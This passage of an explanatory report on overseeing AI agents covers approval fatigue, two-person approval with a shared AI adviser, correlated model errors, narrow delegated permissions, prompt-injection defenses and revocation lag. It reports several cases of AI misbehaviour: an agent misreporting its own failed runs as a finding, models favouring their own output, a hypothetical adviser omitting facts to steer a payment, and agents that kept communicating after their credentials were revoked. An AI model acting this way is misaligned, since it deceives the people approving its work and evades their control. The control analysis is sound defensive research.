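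Planted cases may be more useful for measuring attention than for improving it. The upper limit of 1.2% on dangerous renewals in the Utah example assumed that physicians would notice every one. If planted cases showed that they notice half, the limit would be 2.4%, and if they did no better than Anthropic's testers, it would be almost 9%.

Time limits could help or hurt, depending on whether they set a maximum or a minimum. A deadline for approval encourages a hasty decision, as urgency does in Aghion and Tirole's model. If unanswered requests have to expire, it is safer to treat them as refused. A minimum delay may make people think. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people consider a question before relying on an AI's suggestion, including a forced wait. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they received only an explanation,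 but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

Shorter review sessions are another option, since Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 requests. Yet even early in a session they approved about five in six dangerous commands, so rest alone would not have solved the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and tracking how often they disagree with the agent. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, as well as rechecking long runs of approvals, but did not test either measure.

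### When human review makes a system look safe

Requiring human review can do harm if people trust a system because of it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then make flawed systems seem legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

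Green cites the case of Eric Loomis, who challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores, partly because judges would weigh the scores against other evidence and could disagree with them. The expectation that judges would use their own judgement thus helped justify the program's use, but did not correct any flaws in it.

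Weak review is still better than none if nothing else changes. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, reduces the number carried out by 13.6%. But if the company gives the agent more authority because she is reviewing it, and the agent then attempts 16% more harmful actions, the benefit disappears. The strength of Green's objection therefore depends on how much extra authority an organisation grants because a person is supposed to be checking.

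Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. A company could apply the same standard to its AI agents by planting harmful requests during a trial and counting how many its approvers catch.

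## Two-person approval when the same AI advises both people

A company that doubts one approver will check payments carefully can require two. Suppose the furniture maker requires both its finance director and its operations manager to approve any payment above €10,000. This is separation of duties, the rule that no single person or account can complete a sensitive action alone. It makes fraud harder, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and the second approver may catch a mistake the first one missed.

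### Cashiers, missile crews and the Clark–Wilson model

Accountants have long separated the jobs of authorising payments, handling money and keeping the records. A cashier who also keeps the books can take €500 from the till and hide the theft by recording a refund that never happened. If a colleague keeps the books, the theft leaves the cash €500 short of the recorded amount.

The US military applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. In Minuteman missile control centres, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. But the distance doesn't help if one of the officers can't tell a valid order from a false one.

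David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, applied the rule to computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems mainly protected secrets, whereas businesses worried more about false records. In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change important data only through certified programs that keep it consistent, and the system lists which user may run which program on which data. A person who certifies a program may not run it.

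Clark and Wilson's example is a purchase in four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who controls all four can pay a company that doesn't exist, and the books will still balance. If a different person handles each step, the fraud should be detected unless they conspire. Clark and Wilson accepted that limit, and suggested choosing people for a task at random so that conspirators couldn't count on working together.

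Choosing the two approvers at random does not reduce the risk from a shared AI adviser. Whichever two people the company picks will read the same summary, so they can make the same mistake even if they have never met.

### The arithmetic of a second approval

Suppose each approver misses a bad request with probability p, and their errors have correlation r. Both miss it with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p)

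The first term is the probability if the errors are independent. The probability can't exceed p, so shared errors can add at most p − p², or p(1 − p). The correlation is the fraction of that maximum that they add.

| Each approver misses | Both miss, r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.60% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 5% |
| 30% | 9% | 13.2% | 21.6% | 30% |

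When two approvers each miss 5% of errors, the second catches 95% of the errors the first missed if their misses are independent, but only 38% if their misses have a correlation (r) of 0.6. The same correlation increases joint failures by a larger factor when the approvers are more careful. If each misses only 1% of errors, a correlation of 0.6 makes both approvers 60 times as likely to miss the same error as they would be if their misses were independent.

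An AI summary can easily produce a correlation that high. Suppose both approvers read the AI's summary of the invoice, order and delivery note. In 3% of bad requests, the summary omits the warning sign, such as a changed bank account number, and neither person can notice it. In the other 97%, each person independently overlooks the problem 2% of the time. Each then misses about 4.9% of bad requests overall, and both miss

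0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02² ≈ 3.04%

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Almost all the joint failures come from the summary, so a third or even a tenth approver who read it would leave the rate at 3%. The company's records would meanwhile show several careful people agreeing.

### Shared errors among language models

The furniture maker could give the director an AI system from one company and the manager a system from another. This helps only to the extent that the two systems fail on different requests.

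*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

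These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of r. An approver can be wrong about a bad request only by approving it, so the relevant measure for approvals is how often both models fail on the same request.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure that comes closer to this. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

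(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy match in this way on 91% of questions, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For two equally accurate models that answer only yes or no, the measure equals r. Goel and colleagues extended it to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

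Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

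Tests published in 2026 found the same problem in panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify the relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

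9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained little of the panel's shortfall.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on a general test of 400 pairs and 0.60 on a safety test of 300. Each model was wrong about 8% of the time on the general test. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, the formula for two approvers gives a joint failure rate of 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if the errors were independent.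 Using two companies' models is therefore better than using one model twice, which would leave the rate at 8%, but it gives less than half the reduction that independent errors would.

When one leading model was paired with one smaller open-weight model (one that anyone can download), their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. The smaller models were wrong about 34% of the time, yet a leading model and a smaller one would both be wrong in only about 3.6% of cases. If the smaller model wrongly objected to good requests as often, the pair would raise a great many false alarms. Hossain and colleagues could not establish why the leading models share so many errors.

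These studies used test questions, not payment requests, so the exact correlations may not carry over. Still, correlated errors have appeared in quite different tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found them even between language models and a different type of AI judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

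Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. That matters for approvals because one objection is enough to stop a payment under a two-person rule. A company that lets any of several models block a request would catch more bad requests than a majority vote would, but it would also stop more good ones. The company can't use pairwise correlations alone to predict how many bad requests would get through. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof by Chen that these correlations don't determine the chance that every model in a pool is wrong. For example, if three approvers each miss half of all bad requests and their pairwise correlations are zero, all three could still miss together a quarter of the time, or never.

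The correlation may be even higher when the adviser is the same model that made the request. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that six models, tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, preferred their own output to better human work. Greater capability may not remove this bias. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a study of 20 models in which the more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more so.

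An earlier round of Epoch's tests shows how such a mistake could get past two approvers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was testing to too little text, so 22% of runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Two managers who read only Astra's report could both have approved a larger experiment with the same fault.

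### When people check each other

People share errors too, and hospitals have studied this because many require two nurses to check certain drugs. In a 1992 Australian trial by Kruse and colleagues, the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines when one nurse gave them and 2.12 when two did, so the second nurse apparently failed to prevent about 71% of the errors.

Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of medication checks in 2020 and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors or harm more than single checks. One explanation is that the two checks are rarely independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. In nearly all the required double checks, one nurse had told the other what to expect, for example by reading out the dose she had calculated. These checks were not associated with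 fewer errors than single checks. An AI summary similarly gives both approvers an expectation before they check the request.

Double checks can work better when a mistake is easy to see. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), 54% of nurses working alone noticed that they had the wrong vial, while every pair did. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% of nurses working alone and 33% of pairs noticed. The trial had only 43 pairs, and the nurses knew they were in a simulation.

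A second checker can also make the first less careful. After the September 2001 attacks, the US rushed extra guards to its nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could reduce security in three ways. Adding guards raises the chance that one is a thief's accomplice, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these mechanisms, though a simulation can show only that they are plausible.

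The worry about accomplices applies less to approvals, because an extra approver can only refuse a request, whereas an extra guard with access to the material could steal it. A more serious problem is that approvers may leave the checking to each other. Suppose one approver working alone misses 5% of bad requests. If two approvers' errors are independent, the pair does worse than that only when each misses more than about 22%, since 0.22² is about 5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the pair does worse once each misses more than about 8%. Two people who read the same summary, and each assume that the other has looked at the invoice, could easily become that much less careful.

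### What each arrangement keeps independent

A company can reduce the correlation by changing what the two approvers see or who advises them.

| Arrangement | What stays independent | What can still fail for both | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The facts each person checks | A forgery that covers both sets of facts | More work, and neither person sees the whole case |
| Different AI models | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors the models share, and false source documents | A second system to buy and maintain |
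| One approver without AI | That person's reading of the documents | Problems that are hard for anyone to see | Slower review, and probably more misses by that person |
| Both see the raw transaction | Each person's view of what will happen | Inattention, and details neither understands | Reading time, especially for long or technical requests |

Having the two approvers check different evidence comes closest to what Clark and Wilson had in mind. The director could compare the invoice with the contract while the manager asks the warehouse whether the goods arrived. A summary that misstates the invoice would then mislead only the director. If the supplier's bank account has changed, one of them could call the supplier on a number the company already had. The call takes several minutes, which is reasonable for a €10,000 payment but not for a €30 box of hinges.

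Keeping one approver away from the AI is worthwhile even if she misses many more bad requests without it. In the example of the shared summary, 3.04% of bad requests got past both approvers. Suppose the manager now works from the original documents and misses 10%, independently of the director, who still misses 4.9%. Only 0.49% then get past both. The company would do better to give her the summary only if she missed more than about 61% of bad requests without it. If she needs eight extra minutes for each of 40 payments a month, the arrangement adds a little over five hours to her monthly work.

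Showing both people the raw transaction works well for payments because they only need to check the amount, the recipient and the account number. Ordinary code can display exactly what the bank will receive, beside the account details from the last payment. Showing the raw material works less well for a software release with 20,000 changed lines, which hardly anyone will read in full. The approvers may need a summary, and the company then has to find another way to keep each person's evidence separate.

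### When AI advice outweighs the correlation

AI advice can still reduce joint failures if it makes each approver much more accurate. Suppose two people working independently each miss 5% of bad requests, so both miss the same bad request 0.25% of the time. If AI advice raises the correlation between their misses to 0.6, it has to cut each person's miss rate to about 0.42%, a twelvefold improvement, to keep the joint miss rate at 0.25%. If each person misses 30% without help, advice that produces the same correlation only has to cut each person's miss rate to about 14% to match the joint miss rate without AI.

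When approvers are very inattentive, an AI's advice can make approval safer even if they follow it blindly. In Anthropic's test of planted commands, testers missed 86.4% and the classifier missed 11%. Two testers with independent errors would both approve about 75% of the dangerous commands, while two who simply copied the classifier would approve 11%. In the second case r is 1 and the second approval adds nothing, but the company is still much safer than it would be with two testers working without the AI.

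A company can also let the AI object to requests but not endorse them. Each approver examines the request and records a decision before seeing any advice, and the AI can then block a payment that both have approved. Because the AI can't persuade anyone to approve a bad request, it can only reduce the number that get through, as long as people don't become less careful because they expect it to catch their mistakes. Approvers lose the time a summary would have saved, and someone has to deal with the false alarms.

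These calculations cover only accidental errors and frauds that are no better than average at fooling the AI. A thief with access to the same model can rewrite a forged invoice until the model's summary raises no concerns, then send it to a company where both approvers rely on that summary. An AI adviser with aims of its own could skip this trial and error and leave out the one fact that either approver would have objected to, and so control a payment that it has no permission to make.

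## Narrow, expiring and traceable permissions

Two approvers can stop a bad request only if one of them notices the problem, but if the agent lacks the necessary permission, the request fails even when nobody is paying attention. Much of the research on controlling AI agents therefore focuses on granting them less authority, for a shorter time, with a record of who granted it.

### The confused deputy

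A program's legitimate rights can be dangerous. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that overwrote the billing records of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, and traces the accident to a sensible decision. Tymshare wanted the compiler to record how people used the programming language, so it let the compiler write to any file in the compiler's own folder. The billing records were in that folder too, so a user could get the compiler to overwrite them by naming the file.

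Hardy found no good check to add to the compiler. Refusing every file outside the user's folder would have blocked people who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. In his analysis, the compiler held authority from both Tymshare and the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

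His preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for her output file instead of the file's name. She has no ticket for the billing records, so typing their name would have no effect.

The furniture maker's invoice agent has the same problem when a thief emails it to ask for the supplier list, but capabilities alone help less here. A compiler's code determines which ticket it uses for each purpose, whereas a language model selects a ticket each time, based partly on the thief's email.

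CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes that decision away from the model that reads the email. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each action against the rules before taking it. If an account number came from an emailed invoice, the software can refuse to send money there.

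*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. Debenedetti and his co-authors found that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The planning model must write its program before it sees any results, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, had to add a description of each tool's output format.

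### How to make a grant smaller

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege because it limits the damage from an accident or an error. They also wanted systems to refuse access by default and to check every attempt. Engineers have since developed several ways to apply these principles when one program passes authority to another.

A token can carry its own limits. In a macaroon, a design that Google researchers published in 2014, anyone who holds the token can add a limit, but nobody can remove one. Suppose the invoice agent wants a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of its work, to handle only invoice 118:

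1. The bank has a secret key, k. It combines k with the token's serial number in a hash function and gives the invoice agent the result, t₀ = H(k, serial number).
2. The invoice agent adds a limit by calculating t₁ = H(t₀, "invoice 118 only"). It gives the sub-agent the serial number, the limit and t₁, but keeps t₀ to itself.
3. The sub-agent sends all three to the bank with its request. The bank uses k to recalculate t₀ and then t₁, and accepts the request only if t₁ matches and the request is about invoice 118.

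The sub-agent can't remove the limit, because doing so requires t₀, which it can't work out from t₁. It can add a further limit in the same way, without contacting the bank.

A company can also issue a credential for a single task and set it to expire when the task should be over. A thief who finds the credential in a log file the next day cannot use it, and a forgotten agent loses its access automatically.

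An intermediary can keep the secret away from the agent. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP system, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a separate program that holds the credential carries out only an operation that matches. A hijacked agent can't reveal a password it has never received, though it can still request anything the user has approved. The intermediary also becomes a valuable target, as the broker at Hugging Face did.

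### From the director to the sub-agent

Suppose the finance director asks the invoice agent to settle October's hinge bills, and the agent has a sub-agent compare the documents for each one. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a simple rule for what each should receive:

rights passed on = rights the giver holds ∩ rights the recipient's role allows

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both sets". The invoice agent can read and pay. The company's standard role for checking agents lets them read and also send email. Only reading is in both sets, so the sub-agent can only read.

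| Link in the chain | Files | Actions | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | All company accounts | Read, pay, email, change suppliers' details | €50,000 per payment | When she leaves the post |
| Invoice agent | October's invoices, orders and delivery notes | Read, pay listed suppliers | €5,000 per payment, €20,000 in total | 6 p.m. today |
| Checking sub-agent | The three documents for invoice 118 | Read | None | After ten minutes |

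Prohibitions accumulate along the chain, so the sub-agent inherits every ban on the invoice agent. Muruaga proves that under these rules the resources an agent can affect never increase from one link to the next, provided each agent inherits the record of what the chain has already used. Zhou and Zhang show that without this record, a user who authorises one purchase can end up with two if the agent passes the job to two buyers who may each purchase one item.

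The narrow grant limits what the sub-agent can do directly, but the sub-agent can still persuade others to act. If a forged invoice hijacks it, it can't send money, but it can report that the documents match, and the invoice agent may then pay up to €5,000.

### Recording who authorised whom

The bank also needs to find out who is behind the agent's request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another the agent, and the third records that this user authorised this agent within stated limits. The proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a common login standard, so companies could keep much of their existing software. The paper also suggests that users describe limits in ordinary language, which software would translate into rules that people can inspect.

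These standards work less well for longer chains of agents. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, so a chain needs several tokens nested inside one another. Muruaga adds that OAuth can already record each party in a chain, but this doesn't narrow what each may do.

In Muruaga's own system, software outside the AI model logs every action before carrying it out, and refuses the action if it can't reach the log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so if anyone alters an old entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. An intruder could still delete the most recent entries unnoticed, unless the company regularly publishes the latest hash or keeps the log where nobody can erase it.

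*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), argues that whoever delegates a task should also settle who is responsible for it and how to verify the result. It recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. It also applies Barnard's zone of indifference to AI agents. In a long chain, each agent may pass on any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start can reach the last agent uncorrected. The paper proposes building agents that question ambiguous requests. That would help with honest misunderstandings, but it relies on the judgement of the same models that strangers' text can mislead.

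Restrictions can also be lost when one system passes authority to another, even if each system works correctly. Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 survey sorts the research into four groups: writing rules, identifying agents and passing on authority, checking actions, and controlling where information goes. In their example of a lost restriction, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy allows only that, but the software that issues the credential turns it into a general permission to send mail. The mail server accepts the credential as valid and would deliver any document to anyone. Zhou and Zhang suggest that every tool carry a description of the data it can send and the changes it can make, so that software can compare each action with the original policy. Someone would have to update those descriptions as the tools change.

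### What the limits cost in completed work

Shi, He and colleagues (*Progent*, 2025), Muruaga, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) have all tested systems that check each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. *aiAuthZ* runs the checks on a separate machine. All three used AgentDojo, but with different models and attacks, so the rows below are not a ranking.

| System | Attacks that succeeded without it | With it | Effect on completed tasks |
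|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Muruaga's system (data and money theft) | 75–100% | 0% | 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points fewer |
| *aiAuthZ* (banking tasks) | 0% | 0% | From 100% to 80% |

Muruaga's security test was unusually severe. He assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, and used software to insert the attacker's command after the agent's first legitimate action. Attacks that deleted things fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and attacks that made unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

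He measured the effect on ordinary work separately. The share of completed tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points when the system refused every action that required a person's approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. In banking, the share fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals, while in travel it fell by only 4 points. When Muruaga ran Progent on the same model, both systems stopped every attack and completed similar shares of the tasks. The gap between them in the table is therefore probably due more to differences between the tests than between the systems.

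The *aiAuthZ* result raises the question of whether better models will make these controls unnecessary. Two 2026 models resisted the attack without any help. The system's main effect was to block a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, though it also stopped seven actions that the attacker's text had prompted. With only 20 cases per condition, the test could easily have missed a small risk. Muruaga cites a much larger competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which every model gave in at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success:

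1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An invoice agent that anyone can email has to withstand repeated attempts, so its permissions still matter.

### When the plan comes after the grant

The furniture maker can write a narrow grant for paying invoices because the steps hardly vary. But if the director asks an agent to find out why October's costs rose, nobody can list every file it will need when granting its permissions, because each file may lead the agent to another.

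Progent starts an agent with a narrow set of permissions and lets them change during the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from a colleague. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. In it, the colleague asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's own Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read messages and post. An AI model proposes new rules, and a program called a solver checks whether they would allow anything the old rules did not. If so, someone has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In the AgentDojo benchmark, 6% of changes needed approval.

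A request to widen the grant may be legitimate or come from an attacker, and both kinds appear in the text the agent reads. In the main test, Shi and colleagues had the system accept every request, to imitate a careless user. The fall to 1.0% therefore came from the rules the AI model wrote, not from the approval step. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, but that person was presumably more attentive than most of Anthropic's testers.

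Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should also influence the choice of plan. An agent could write a report by processing the company's records locally, or by sending a larger set of records to an outside service. If it chooses the outside service, it may receive only the permissions that plan needs and still have more access than the report requires. They suggest giving the agent just enough access to explore, then having it look for a plan that fits its existing permissions and request more only if it finds none.

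Many agents choose needlessly powerful tools when left to themselves, and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors make this more common. Each of its 544 test scenarios offered three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, any of which could do the job, but the ordinary tools failed with a temporary error on the first attempt. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

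In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a label to each tool that gave its level of power and a cost from 1 to 10. This reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. In the best case, the share of tasks that an agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

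Parkinson and colleagues also propose enforcing such costs with a budget, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent borrows extra permissions for a limited time, and each uses up the budget for as long as the agent holds it. Reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. The total is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of a dangerous combination that the agent has already acquired. Take the combination of text from strangers, private data and a way to send information out. With one of the three, the multiplier is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third whatever the budget.

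Suppose a coding agent has read bug reports from strangers and is about to repair a public program. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units of its permission budget a minute. Write access would also give it a way to publish information, so reading and writing use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, or 240 for twenty minutes. In a simulated example, an agent that read first and held write access for only six minutes used 93 units. Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and have not tested whether real agents would limit their use of permissions in this way. They also note that a budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but a leak can take only seconds.

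Conditions can change after permission is granted, even if the agent's plan doesn't. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue. The order carries the current version number of the agent's authority, 41. Before the order reaches the broker, new evidence leads the system to tighten the agent's limits, and the version becomes 42. The last checkpoint rejects the order because its version number is out of date. A change to the agent itself, such as a new model or a newly learned skill, could trigger the same kind of review. Shajari tested the method only with a simulated broker, and the method can respond only to changes the system detects.

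### Harm within the permissions

Muruaga acknowledges that his system controls which actions an agent may take and in what combinations, "not whether a single authorized action is the right one". In another set of tests, InjecAgent, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which required two steps. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take.

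Harmful combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email, are easier to block if someone has anticipated them. Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden pairs and records what the agent has done during the session. When he removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data theft in InjecAgent rose from zero to 39.9%. Some leaks involve no forbidden pair, so the list also needs sequences of three or more actions. For example, an agent might read a file, copy its contents into a shared document and then send that document to a colleague. An attacker can still get around the list by having the agent read in one session and send in the next.

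Some dangerous pairs are a normal part of the job. The furniture maker's agent has to read invoices and answer suppliers' emails, so the company can't forbid it to do both. Muruaga lets the user declare such a pair necessary before the session starts, but this also lifts the ban for the attacker. The company can then narrow the permissions, for example by allowing replies only to addresses already on file. The agent could still tell a listed supplier what its competitor charges while using only files and addresses that the company approved.

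## How quickly revoked authority stops working

When an agent does harm with permissions it properly holds, its principal can still take those permissions away. Revocation lag is the time between the moment authority should end and the moment it stops working everywhere. It has four parts:

revocation lag = time to notice + time to decide + time to reach every system + time to find what is left

Revoking authority can leave behind copies of a credential, open sessions, and accounts that someone created while the authority lasted. People are often slow to notice an intrusion. In the 2024 cases investigated by Mandiant, a Google company, intruders had typically been inside for 11 days before anyone detected them.

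### A cancelled token and a surviving account

Suppose the furniture maker's help-desk agent can create accounts, because new employees need them. At 9:00 on a Monday, a thief copies the agent's token from a log file. Two minutes later the thief uses it to create an administrator account called "backup-sync".

- At 13:00 the technician notices that the help-desk agent has been logging in from an unfamiliar address.
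- At 13:20 the director agrees to stop the agent, although two new employees are still waiting for accounts. The technician cancels the token, and the login server refuses it within a second.
- At 14:20 a session that the thief had opened in the accounting system expires. Until then the accounting system had no reason to check the token again.
- Nine days later, a colleague goes through the list of administrators and wonders who owns "backup-sync".

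The company's records would correctly show that cancelling the token took one second, but the full lag is 4 hours + 20 minutes + 1 hour + 9 days, or about 221 hours. The 9 days make up 98% of it. Noticing the theft twice as fast would have saved only two hours.

The new account survives because it doesn't depend on the stolen token. In 2023 the security company CrowdStrike described intruders using the same trick on Amazon's cloud service. They used a stolen key to request a temporary session, which can last up to 36 hours and keeps working after the victim deletes the key. OpenAI also had to revoke access twice in July 2026. It cancelled the credentials that its agents had taken on 4 July, but by 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

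A login server can shorten the last part if it records which account created each new account. The technician could then suspend everything the help-desk agent had created since 9:00, including "backup-sync". She would also suspend any legitimate accounts the agent had created in that time, which would cause little disruption at a furniture maker but more at a company that hires hundreds of people a week.

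Finding what access remains also requires reading logs. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the intrusion logs and map the credentials the intruders had touched, and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Tokens checked centrally and tokens that simply expire

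How fast a cancelled token stops working depends on which system checks it. In one design, the accounting system queries the login server every time it receives a token, so a cancellation takes effect at the next request. However, this adds a query to every request, and if the login server fails, nobody can work.

In the other design, the token carries its own expiry time and the login server's signature. The accounting system checks both without contacting the login server, so it keeps accepting a cancelled token until the token expires. If tokens last an hour and the company cancels one at a random moment, the cancelled token will work for another 30 minutes on average and an hour at most.

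Many companies combine the two designs. The agent holds a short-lived token for its work and a longer-lived one that it can use only to get new short-lived tokens from the login server. Cancelling the longer-lived token stops the agent from getting new ones. Microsoft's ordinary access tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes. Microsoft also notifies some services directly of a cancellation, which then usually takes effect almost at once but can take up to 15 minutes. Those services can therefore safely accept tokens that last up to 28 hours.

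Even a central record takes time to change, because large services keep copies of it on many servers. In December 2025 the security company OFFENSAI showed that a deleted Amazon access key kept working for about four seconds. That is too short for a person to do much, but a program that noticed the deletion could use the old key to create a new one. Actions already waiting in a queue pose a similar problem, so Shajari has the last checkpoint compare each order with the agent's current authority.

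### Why web certificates are harder to cancel

A company can tell its own accounting system that a token is no longer good. A certificate authority has to get the same message to the browsers of people it has never dealt with. Engineers have tried four methods:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | The browser downloads the authority's list of cancelled certificates | Lists can be very large, and browsers may rely on old copies for days |
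| Online status check | The browser queries the authority about one certificate | It slows the page and reveals which site the person is visiting |
| Browser-distributed list | The browser's maker collects cancellations and sends them to every copy | It protects people only from the cancellations the maker includes |
| Short lifetime | The certificate soon expires without any message | A thief can use it until then |

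Most browsers also load a page when an online check gets no answer, since otherwise a breakdown at one certificate authority would make thousands of sites unreachable. But a thief who can divert someone's traffic to a fake bank site can usually block the check as well, so the browser will often load the fake site even if its certificate has been revoked.

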